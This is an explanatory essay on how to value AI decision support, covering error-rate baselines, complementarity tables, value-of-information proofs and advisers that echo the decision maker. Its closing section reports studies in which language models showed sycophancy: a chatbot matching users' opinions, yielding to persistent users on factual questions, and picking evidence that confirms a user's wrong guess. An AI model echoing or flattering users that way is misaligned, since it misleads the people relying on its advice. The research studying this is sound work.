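# The value of decision support that disagrees with the decision maker

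## Decision support and how its value is measured

A decision support system is software that recommends an option or estimates a quantity relevant to a decision, while a person keeps the final say. Radiologists use such systems to look for tumours on scans, and judges in some American courts receive a computed risk assessment before they rule on bail. People often say these arrangements keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a recommendation takes effect only after someone has had the chance to accept or reject it.

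*What does it mean to provide decision support* (Richard, Mayag and colleagues, 2020) traces work on computer-aided diagnosis back to the 1950s. Programs of the early 1980s typically asked the physician about a patient's symptoms and returned suggested diagnoses. By the end of that decade, specialists had begun to turn away from what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the physician simply follows the program. Once the physician is free to refuse, the decision has two contributors, and it is reasonable to ask what each adds. One of them seems superfluous if the person and the system would always pick the same option, and when they differ, the outcome depends largely on how the person responds.

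Suppose a radiologist reads a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast from a woman without symptoms, and must decide whether to recall her for further tests. A system analyses the same images and recommends recall or no recall, but the radiologist makes the final decision. A disagreement occurs when the system recommends a different option from the one the radiologist chose, or would have chosen, without it. An override occurs when the final decision differs from the recommendation. A disagreement can occur without an override, as when a radiologist who was inclined not to recall the woman follows the system's recommendation to recall her.

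### Which judgement comes first

Whether anyone can see that disagreement depends on whether the radiologist writes down an answer before the recommendation appears. If so, the record holds the radiologist's initial answer, the recommendation and the final decision, and anyone can count how often the first two differed and which one the final decision followed. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes this order as common in practice. It gives the example of ClearRead Xray, a product that hundreds of institutions use and that offers its advice after the physician's initial interpretation.

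If the radiologist sees the recommendation from the start, the record holds only the recommendation and the final decision. When both are "recall", the record doesn't show whether the radiologist would have recalled the woman anyway or would have sent her home without the advice. A match rate of 95% is therefore possible whether the advice changed many decisions or none.

Whether people see a system's output early or late also affects their decisions, though the effect may be small. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the system's output together with the image, and eight had to give provisional answers first. Final answers matched the system's on 91% of findings in the system-first group and 89% in the person-first group. Most findings are absent in most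 dogs, so high agreement is easy to reach. The gap was wider for findings the system had flagged, which radiologists marked as present 71% of the time when they saw the flag at once and 65% when they saw it later. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar effect among shoppers, whose ratings followed an AI-written summary more closely when it came before other users' reviews than after them.

Person-first reading has a drawback, because people anchor on their own first answers too. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, person-first radiologists changed their minds on only 70 of 10,560 findings. Those 70 were about 5% of the cases where their provisional answer differed from the system's. Some studies strengthen this anchoring by showing readers their earlier answers. In the mammography experiment behind *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic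 Confidence*, readers worked unaided, waited four weeks, and then reviewed the same examinations with both the system's output and their own earlier ratings visible. The paper therefore treats the results as a measure of reassessment, which is different from what the readers would have concluded if they had used the system from the start.

A third design randomises whether the decision maker sees the recommendation, so nobody has to give a provisional answer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a bail recommendation in a randomly selected subset of hearings. The researchers computed the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and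 in about 25% when the judge had. The difference estimates how much seeing the recommendation increased agreement with it. This estimate holds only in aggregate, because the judge decided each defendant's case either with the recommendation or without it, and nobody can say which defendants would have fared differently.

Randomising matters because people otherwise choose when to use a system, and the system's output can influence that choice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a large study in which this happened. Radiologists could already see the system's "normal" tag in the worklist, and some used the AI-supported viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The women in the AI and non-AI groups were therefore no longer comparable, and the researchers had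 to change their analysis plan.

### Two baselines

Two questions tend to run together when people ask whether decision support works. One is what the system adds to the person, and the baseline for it is the person alone. The other is what the person adds to the system, and the baseline is the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement over the person "human augmentation", and reserve "synergy" for combinations that beat both the person and the system. Others call the latter complementarity, the term used from here on. In terms of error rates $L$ it requires

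$$L_{\text{together}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{system}}).$$

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show how much the measured value of decision support can depend on whether it is compared with people alone or the system alone. Both used the same design, with a system that was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the system 69%, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the system alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the system 90%, better than either alone.

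The right baseline depends on the alternative to decision support. Where the law requires a human decision, the system cannot be used alone, so the aided person should be compared with the unaided person. Without that requirement, improving on the unaided person may be too easy a test. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies pair people with a system more accurate than they are, so people could improve simply by always following it. In that case, legal and ethical reasons aside, it is hard to see why a person should take part.

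Most research compares people using AI only with people working alone, the easier baseline to beat. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, covering creative work as well as decisions. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of system, had found the same pattern (0.64 above people alone, 0.23 below the better of the two). These averages hide large differences between experiments, and the studies that tested the AI alone may not be typical. Still, a claim that a system "improves decisions" is probably based on a comparison with the person alone, unless the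 source says otherwise.

Complementarity, in which a person and a model together outperform either one alone, does occur. In an inventory-management experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people working with a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two baselines, "human-only" and the language model without a person. Both baselines included the output of a conventional inventory algorithm, so the experiment measures what the person and the language model add to each other on top of that algorithm.

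### Four possible outcomes

One small table can show the two baselines. It could cover 100 mammograms that the radiologist and the system have each assessed independently, with the correct answer for each one known later.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

The radiologist alone scores 60 + 10 = 70 and the system alone scores 60 + 20 = 80. They disagree in 10 + 20 = 30 cases, and because there are only two options, exactly one of them is right each time. If the radiologist leaves the agreed answers unchanged, the final score is 60 plus the number of disagreements resolved correctly, up to a maximum of 90. The last 10 cases stay wrong because both gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to signal the mistake.

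The pair has to settle more than 10 of the 30 disagreements correctly to beat the person alone, and more than 20 to beat the system alone. If it settles 15 correctly, its final score is 75, which is five points above the person alone and five below the system alone. Someone could therefore correctly report either a gain or a loss, depending on which comparison they made. A radiologist who tossed a coin over every disagreement would also get 15 right on average, so in this example improving on the unaided person takes no judgement.

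The two accuracy figures don't determine the rest of the table. A person who scores 70 and a system that scores 80 might both be right in as many as 70 cases, if the system gets everything right that the person does. They would then disagree in only 10 cases, and resolving every disagreement correctly would yield 80, no better than the system alone. They might instead both be right in as few as 50 cases and never both be wrong. They would then disagree in 50 cases, and the possible score would be 100. So the room for complementarity depends on whether the two make different mistakes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about photographs of the retina, where human readers can correct the system's errors only if they don't share them.

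The more accurate system is therefore not always the better adviser, as Wolczynski and colleagues argue. If the system in the table were replaced with one that scores only 70 but is right in 25 of the 30 cases the radiologist gets wrong, the best achievable score would rise from 90 to 95. But the two would then disagree in 50 cases, and the radiologist would have to resolve all of them. Experts spend considerable time on advice that contradicts them, and Wolczynski and colleagues would count that time against the system before crediting it with any value.

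Real counts are similar to the invented ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) fills in such tables for seven clinical datasets, which was possible because all the studies used the person-first order. In one study, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with the help of a simulated system. The radiologist and the system were both right in 62% of readings, only the radiologist was right in 14%, only the system in 18%, and neither in 5%. The radiologists alone scored 76%, the system alone 80%, and the radiologists with the system 77%. They would have scored roughly 95% with the system if every disagreement had ended with the correct answer. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and the system was right in 238 of those 440.

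Endoscopists assessing video clips of colorectal lesions scored 77% alone and 80% with a real tool, which scored 73% by itself. This was one of the three datasets, out of seven, that showed complementarity. It also shows that the assumption about agreed answers is a simplification, because in 245 of about 10,600 readings the endoscopist and the tool began with the same wrong answer and the endoscopist ended with the right one, and in another 173 they both began with the right answer and the endoscopist ended with a wrong one.

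With more than two options, the radiologist and the system can disagree and both be wrong. Radiologists often grade a mammogram on a scale of suspicion instead of choosing between recall and no recall. If the radiologist picks grade 2, the system picks grade 4, and the correct grade is 3, neither is right. Some of the 10 cases in the bottom right cell could therefore be disagreements too, and choosing the better of the two proposals would not give the correct grade, though a third answer might. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person and a system who exchange information can settle on an option that neither had proposed, so a disagreement may be useful even when neither side has the answer.

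These counts depend on a standard of correctness, and standards vary in quality. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used laboratory examination of tissue to confirm cancers and two years of normal follow-up to rule them out, which is about as reliable as such standards get. In the study of dog X-rays, a finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. The panel members agreed with one another only weakly, so an "error" in that study may just be a minority opinion.

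In bail cases, a judge who demands cash bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it, so no one can complete the four cells. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising whether judges receive the recommendation still makes it possible to estimate the difference between their error rates with and without it, even though neither rate is known separately. For the system alone, they can give only a range. Some choices, such as one between two careers that are good in different ways, may have no correct answer for later events to reveal, so there would be nothing to enter in the table.

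## Why advice that cannot change a decision has no value

If the system in the mammogram table had recommended whatever the radiologist was about to do anyway, the pair would have scored 70, the same as the radiologist alone. A more general argument starts from this observation:

1. Decision support is valuable only through the decisions people make with it.
2. An always-agreeing adviser, whose recommendation matches the person's own choice whatever the facts are, changes no decision.
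3. So an always-agreeing adviser has no value.
4. Consulting an adviser costs something, in money, time or attention.
5. So consulting an always-agreeing adviser is worse than consulting nobody.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the rest, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4. Premise 1 is the most open to objection, because a second opinion that confirms the first may comfort a patient or protect a doctor in court, and neither benefit depends on a different decision. Premise 2 fails if agreement makes the decision maker more confident and that changes a later decision, such as whether to order another test. Premise 4 fails if using the system saves money by replacing a more expensive second opinion.

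Premise 2 also depends on the words "whatever the facts are". A physician who knows that an adviser will agree with her whatever the facts are can predict its answer from her own, so she learns nothing from it. An adviser that has agreed with her so far, but would have disagreed had the facts been different, is not an always-agreeing adviser in this sense.

### The value of information

Decision theorists have a measure that makes premise 1 exact. Let $a$ stand for an option, $\theta$ for the unknown facts, $u(a,\theta)$ for the payoff of that option given those facts, and $s$ for a signal such as a recommendation. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after the signal, minus the value of the best choice before it:

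$$V = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

In 1966, Ronald Howard illustrated the value of information with the example of a firm bidding for a contract. If the firm learns its rivals' lowest bid, it can bid just below it, or stay out if that bid is lower than the expected cost of the work. The information is worth the extra profit the firm expects from adjusting its bid.

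For an ideal reasoner who gets the signal free, $V$ is never negative. To see why, split the second term up by signal, which leaves its value unchanged:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)] = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]$$

Both terms of $V$ now add up the same quantities. Without the signal, the person must pick one option for every possible signal, while with it they can pick a separate option for each. Choosing after seeing the signal can't do worse on average, because they can still pick the same option every time. It does better unless one option is best, or tied for best, after every possible signal, in which case $V$ is zero.

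The best-known version of this proof is a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the note to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should use the probability based on everything they know about the race instead of the one based only on who the jockey is, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that a person with consistent preferences expects to do at least as well by using more evidence, provided that getting it takes no money or effort. He also counted looking through one's own records as an observation. By that standard, a system supplies information when it points out a test result that the physician had on file but overlooked.

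Ramsey (1990) had already proved a version in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page manuscript from the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

### Two advisers

Suppose a physician thinks that a patient has a disease with probability 0.7. She can treat or not treat, and a correct choice has a value of 1 and a wrong one 0. Without advice, she should treat, which has an expected value of 0.7. Before deciding, she can ask one of two advisers, who each report "disease" or "no disease". One is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, whether the patient is ill or healthy. For 100 such patients, of whom 70 are ill, the counts are as follows.

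| | 60% adviser | 90% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of "no disease" | 46 | 34 |
| of which the patient is healthy | 18 | 27 |
| of which the patient is ill | 28 | 7 |
| Probability of disease after "no disease" | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Best choice after "no disease" | treat | don't treat |
| Correct choices if she always treats | 70 | 70 |
| Correct choices if she always follows the report | 60 | 90 |
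| Value of the advice | 0 | 0.2 |

The 60% adviser contradicts the physician in nearly half of all cases. Each time, she should lower her estimate of the probability of disease from 0.7 to 0.61, which is still high enough to justify treatment. If she withheld treatment whenever the adviser reported "no disease", she would spare 18 healthy patients in every 100 an unnecessary treatment but leave 28 ill ones untreated. The report is therefore worth nothing to her, because it should never change her decision. With the 90% adviser, following the report corrects 27 decisions per 100 patients and makes 7 wrong, a net gain of 20 correct decisions, or 0.2 per patient.

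Advice raises the physician's expected payoff only if it can move her probability across the point where her best choice changes. The geometric argument for this goes back to Ramsey's note, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reproduces his drawing. The physician expects a payoff of $p$ if she treats and $1-p$ if she doesn't, where $p$ is her probability that the patient is ill. If we plot the larger of the two against $p$, the graph is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. The 60% adviser moves her from 0.7 to either 0.78 or 0.61. Both points lie on the same straight arm of the V, so her average payoff is still 0.7. The 90% adviser moves her to either 0.95 or 0.21, which lie on different arms. The payoffs there are 0.95 and 0.79, and their average, weighted by how often each report comes, is 0.9.

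In this example, an adviser that is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients has to be right more than 70% of the time to have any value. That threshold can change with the stakes. Suppose that sparing a healthy patient the treatment is worth 2 points instead of 1, perhaps because the treatment is a dangerous operation. Without advice, the physician should still treat, since 0.7 is more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. But after a "no disease" from the 60% adviser, she should now withhold treatment. Over 100 patients, she loses 28 points by leaving ill patients untreated and gains 36 by sparing healthy ones, so the same adviser is now worth 0.08 points per patient. An adviser can therefore have value even if it is right less often than the physician would be by herself.

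Disagreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of value, at least when the adviser only recommends an option. Support that reports an estimate or a warning is more complicated, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and they use different evidence, so their errors are independent.

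Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill. The doctor flags 70 of them, along with 999 healthy people, so a patient the doctor flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. The system's flag on its own is equally weak evidence. The system also flags 49 of the doctor's 70 true cases but only about 10 of the 999 healthy people, so a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill.

Suppose treatment makes sense only when the probability of illness is above 50%, and neither the doctor nor the system would recommend treating anyone based on their own evidence alone. A system that showed only its recommendation would agree with the doctor about every patient, so it would be worthless. If the same system showed its flags, it would change the decision for about 59 patients, 49 of them ill. So when a system's recommendations always match the doctor's, the system may have nothing to add, or its designers may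 have hidden the information that would have helped.

Like the mammograms, but more extremely, this case shows that a system's performance alone can differ from its value as an adviser. The system is almost useless alone but valuable in combination. A system that works from the same X-ray as an expert may perform well alone and still add almost nothing to the expert's judgment. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between a system's value alone and its value as an adviser can be any number from zero upwards.

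### One case and a policy of consulting

One objection is that good advisers usually agree with the people they advise. The 90% adviser confirms the physician's choice for 66 of 100 patients, and it would be strange to call it useless for those patients and useful for the rest.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, dealt with this by defining two quantities. One is the value of a particular result, which the decision maker can work out only once the result is in:

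$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[u(a_s,\theta)\mid s] - \mathbb{E}[u(a',\theta)\mid s]$$

Here $a'$ is the option that was best beforehand and $a_s$ is the option that is best after signal $s$. If they are the same option, the signal was worth zero. Whether to ask for advice depends on the average of $v(s)$ over all possible signals, which equals the $V$ defined earlier.

For the 90% adviser, $v$ is 0 for the 66 patients where it agrees with the physician. For the other 34 it is 0.79 − 0.21, or about 0.59, and the average over all 100 is 0.2. Subtracting 0.05 for the burden of each consultation leaves a loss of 0.05 on each of the 66 and a gain of about 0.54 on each of the 34, an average gain of 0.15 per patient. The physician can't consult only about the 34, because she doesn't know which they are until she has asked. The value therefore comes from a policy of consulting about every patient, and agreement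 in one case is not evidence against that policy.

After ten agreements in a row, however, the physician has fairly good grounds to suspect that her adviser always agrees. If every patient is like the one in the example, the 90% adviser has about a one in eight chance of agreeing five times in a row, and about a one in 64 chance of agreeing ten times in a row.

Suspicion of an adviser who always agrees should grow faster when a useful adviser would disagree more often. If a useful adviser would disagree in only one case in 100, it would still have about a 37% chance of agreeing 100 times in a row, so such a run is weak evidence against an adviser. This makes advisers hard to judge in screening, where most people are healthy and any two competent readers will usually agree.

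Subtracting a cost from a benefit assumes that both are in the same units. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought this possible more often than one might expect. They describe a clinic director who has to choose between an old drug and a new one with unpleasant side effects. The director can count the benefit in patients cured, and can put the side effects on the same scale by asking how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to make up for them. They also point out that no advice can be worth more than knowing the truth. In the physician's example, this limits any adviser's value to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the physician can decline a consultation that costs more than that without finding out how accurate the adviser is.

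### How advice can do harm

Skyrms lists several unstated assumptions in the short proof that free information never hurts. Getting the information must not change the facts. In Skyrms's counterexample, taken from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. The person must also revise their beliefs correctly, choose the best option given those beliefs, and be certain beforehand that they will do both. A compulsive loser who would respond to the truth by deliberately picking the worst option is better off not learning it.

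Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even if the person can't say what they learned, as long as they trust the coming change of mind. Trust here means that if the physician found out today that she would end up at 0.61, she would be willing to adopt 0.61 today. This matters for decision support because a recommendation often shifts an expert's opinion without supplying a reason the expert could state. But a physician who expects a persuasive but unreliable system to move her to 0.3 doesn't trust the change in this sense, so the theorem gives her no reason to look at the output.

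Even for ideal reasoners, the result depends on which theory of rational choice is correct. Good's proof uses a theory that keeps a person's acts separate from the state of the world. The theorem fails under a rival theory, evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it.

Skyrms's example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A person may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would leave the transparent one. Before the person chooses, the predictor offers a free look inside the opaque box, and it is just as reliable about people who look. Followers of the evidential theory would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the million isn't there, so they refuse the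 look.

Another exception concerns people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that a probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not hold for them under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. This exception may matter more in practice, since few people could give an exact probability for most of the decisions they face.

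Most failures have simpler causes, such as deferring to a less accurate adviser. An ideal physician loses nothing by hearing the 60% adviser, because she ignores it, but a physician who defers to it gets 60 patients right instead of 70.

A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a physician can use a laboratory test that is right 70% of the time and her own examination, which is right 80% of the time. When they conflict, she should trust the examination, so on her own she is right 80% of the time. A system then analyses the same test and recommends whatever it indicates.

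This system adds no new information, but it disagrees with her in the 38% of cases where the test and the examination conflict. If she treats its recommendation as independent evidence, she in effect counts the test twice. Two independent tests of that quality would together outweigh the examination, so she now follows the test in every conflict, and her accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The disagreement changed her decisions, but only in the kinds of cases where her original decision was more likely to be right.

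Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They express the effect of advice as a difference between two terms:

$$\text{actual gain} = v(A\mid H) - \text{penalty for misuse}$$

Here $v(A\mid H)$ is the most that an ideal reasoner who already has the person's information $H$ could gain from the advice $A$. It can't be negative. The penalty measures how far the person's choices fall short of the ideal ones, and when it is larger than $v(A\mid H)$, the person would have done better without the advice. The exact version covers measures such as squared error, but the same calculation works for counting correct answers. In the laboratory example, $v(A\mid H)$ is 0 and the penalty is 0.1.

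People can miss much of the useful information in advice even when it helps them overall. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much useful information people's decisions contained, as a share of all the information available for the task. The system's predictions contained about 65%, and people's unaided decisions about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have achieved by copying the predictions. Amin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions.

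In Amin and colleagues' model, whether advice helps a person who neglects correlation depends on how much of the system's evidence the person already has. If the overlap is small, even a weak system helps. If it is moderate, a weak system does harm, so it is best to withhold the advice until the system is strong enough to help. If the overlap is high, giving the person advice is never the best option. It is better to leave the decision to the person while the system is weak and to the system once it is strong.

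## What agreement can still be worth

When the 90% adviser confirmed the physician's plan to treat, her probability that the patient was ill rose from 0.7 to 0.95. The report still had a value of zero, because she would have treated the patient anyway. That value is correct if her only options are to treat or not treat. But physicians can usually also order another test, wait a day or start with a small dose, and the best option may be different at 0.95 than at 0.7.

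### How much agreement should raise confidence

Suppose a person choosing between two answers is right 70% of the time and an adviser is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning the adviser is right equally often whether the person is right or wrong. In 100 cases, both are right in 56 (100 × 0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6 (100 × 0.3 × 0.2). They agree in these 62 cases, so when the adviser agrees, the person's answer is about 90% likely to be right (56/62).

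The more often the adviser repeats the person's answer without looking at the case, the more often the two agree, and the weaker each agreement is as evidence that the answer is right.

| Per 100 cases | Never echoes | Echoes half the time | Always echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 62 | 81 | 100 |
| of which both are right | 56 | 63 | 70 |
| Chance of being right after agreement | 90% | 78% | 70% |
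| Disagreements | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| of which the adviser is right | 24 | 12 | – |

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If the person is right with probability $p$, the adviser's own answers are right with probability $q$, and the adviser echoes with probability $e$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{e+(1-e)\,q}{e+(1-e)(1-q)}$$

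The last fraction is the rate at which the adviser agrees with right answers divided by the rate at which it agrees with wrong ones. An adviser that never echoes agrees with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the fraction is 4, and its agreement raises the person's odds of being right from 7:3 to 28:3. If it echoes half the time, it agrees with 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the fraction falls to 1.5. If it always echoes, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. So agreement is evidence that the person is right only if the adviser is less likely to agree when the person is wrong.

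Echoing doesn't weaken disagreement in the same way. The adviser that echoes half the time disagrees half as often as the one that never echoes, but it is right in the same proportion of disagreements (12 of 19, or 63%). Someone who knows that an adviser tends to echo should discount its agreement but take its disagreement at face value.

Even if the system doesn't echo the decision maker, their agreement is weaker evidence when both rely on some of the same information, as the physician and the system did with the laboratory test.

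### Choices that depend on confidence

To see how agreement can have value, suppose the person in the table is a physician who can also order a scan that always gives the right answer. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each scan subtracts 0.2 points. Without an adviser, she should scan everyone, which earns 80 points per 100 patients, compared with 70 if she trusts her own judgment.

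With the adviser that never echoes, she can skip the scan whenever the two agree. She gets 56 of those 62 patients right. She scans the other 38, which earns 38 × 0.8 = 30.4 points, for a total of 86.4. The adviser is worth 6.4 points per 100 patients, and all of this comes from the agreements, because when the adviser disagrees she orders the scan, as she would have without advice.

The adviser that echoes half the time is worth nothing here, because its agreement makes her only 78% sure and the scan is the better choice below 80%. If she mistakes it for an independent adviser, she skips the scan for 81 patients and earns 78.2 points, less than she would earn with no adviser. If she makes the same mistake about an adviser that always echoes, she scans no one and earns 70 points.

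The argument against always-agreeing advisers relied on too narrow a description of the options. "Treat now" and "scan first, then treat" are different options, even if the patient ends up with the same treatment, and the independent adviser's agreement moved the physician from one to the other. An always-agreeing adviser therefore "changes no decision" only if it also doesn't change whether to keep looking for evidence, when to act or how much to commit. For example, a bettor at even odds who wants the fastest long-run growth of her money should stake 40% of it on an answer that is 70% likely to be right, and about 80% on one that is 90% likely.

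With that amendment, the argument holds. An adviser that agrees regardless of the facts leaves the odds at 7:3, so no option becomes better for someone who knows the adviser always agrees. But an adviser can be useful even if it never changes the final diagnosis or treatment.

Agreement that a case is uncertain can support a decision to gather more information. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive-care physicians to think aloud about patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A system gave one patient an even chance of needing drugs to raise her blood pressure. One physician agreed, and decided to give her a small amount of fluid first to see how she responded.

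### Time, reassurance, records and blame

People also credit agreement with benefits that have little to do with choosing the right option. Of these, saving time is the most closely related to decision quality. If agreement justifies skipping a scan, the time saved is a real gain, and it depends on the adviser's independence. An adviser that only repeats the decision maker's view may also save time, because people stop checking sooner. But if being 70% sure is enough to stop, they can stop without asking anyone.

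Reassurance benefits the person who feels it, and a system that only repeats their view can provide it as well as a good adviser can. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the most common form of agreement was confirmation, in which the system supported a view the physician already held. One physician felt "a little reassurance" on seeing that most clinicians had made the same choice for similar patients. That shared choice may be weak evidence that the physician was right, since doctors with similar training are likely to share some of their mistakes. The researchers did not score the treatment plans, so the study does not show whether the added confidence was justified. They also left out many cases in which physicians agreed with the system but said it had not influenced them.

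Reassurance may appeal to people more because they feel understood than because they feel surer of the answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a chatbot for three weeks or had no chatbot. Users of an agreeable chatbot became more inclined than users of a neutral one to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family. The shift was linked to feeling understood, and greater certainty did not explain it.

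A written record of agreement may help a colleague who takes over the case or reviews it later, but it can improve later decisions only if the agreement was informative. In *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system*, Johnson, Evans and colleagues (2015) studied a tool that advised clinicians in English chest pain clinics on tests and medication. The tool prompted them to record whether they agreed with its recommendation and why. But the researchers saw some clinicians answer its questions about the patient's pain in a way that matched their own judgment or produced a particular recommendation. In those cases the tool only repeated the clinician's view, and a colleague reading the record would think that two sources had agreed when there was only one.

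Of the benefits of agreement, shared responsibility has the least to do with decision quality. A doctor who faces a complaint may point out that the system recommended the same treatment, which can affect who is blamed if the patient is harmed but doesn't make harm less likely. Sharing responsibility could indirectly improve decisions if fear of blame had been leading the doctor to order needless tests, but it could also make them worse if the doctor takes less care as a result.

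### How people use confirmation

In *Normative or Confirmative*, Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues asked 481 people to classify items using some initial information. Participants could pay for further decision support, which was correlated with that information to varying degrees. They bought it more often when it was uncorrelated, which is the better choice according to the theory of the value of information. This suggests that they did not mainly want to hear that they were right. Correlated support reduced their performance, as one would expect if they counted the same evidence twice. So people seem to have some sense of which advice is worth buying, but redundant advice can still mislead them once they have it.

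Clinicians in the chest pain study were less interested in new information. They used the tool for 86% of patients, but in two thirds of the 40 consultations researchers observed, they opened it only after they had told the patient their decision and the patient had left. They disagreed with its recommendations about tests in almost half of the observed cases and kept their original decision every time. Johnson and colleagues describe this as using the tool for "decision feedback" instead of decision support.

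The researchers also worked out what the tool would have recommended for patients seen before the clinics had it. Clinicians' decisions about tests matched the tool's recommendations for 74% of patients before it arrived and 75% afterwards. The sample was small (285 patients), and the clinicians had other reasons to ignore the advice, since some recommended scans were hard to get and the tool did not consider the treadmill test that the clinics relied on. Still, the tool was unlikely to change a decision that the clinician had already told the patient. The clinicians trusted it most when the diagnosis was obvious and they probably needed less help.

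Where guidelines already settled the decision, physicians in the sepsis study didn't want new information and valued only a system that confirmed their plan. They saw more potential for new evidence in complex cases, but they doubted that the system could take everything relevant into account.

### Language models that agree with their users

Large language models make echoing a common problem, because people often tell a chatbot what they think before asking for its advice. Researchers call these models' tendency to agree with users or flatter them "sycophancy". It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

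In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users on three sets of opinion questions. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's view 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. If it always either echoed the user or ignored the user's view, it would have echoed the user in roughly 43% to 60% of cases, close to the middle column of the table above.

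Echoing was much rarer on factual questions when a user only suggested a wrong answer, but persistent users had more effect. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model ended up right on 60% of questions. That rose to 82% when the model was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and fell to 9% when it was instructed to put agreement first. All versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test that didn't include a user's opinion, so the gap came from how readily they gave in to the user.

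A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model may be justified in moving somewhat towards it. *BASIL* (2025) allows for this by comparing a model's probabilities with and without someone's opinion in the prompt, then checking whether the opinion moves them closer to or further from the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

A chatbot can also echo a user by choosing which evidence to present. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule. Someone who guessed "goes up by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, or 2-8-14,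 which shows that the guess is wrong. These were the results for four versions of the chatbot:

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

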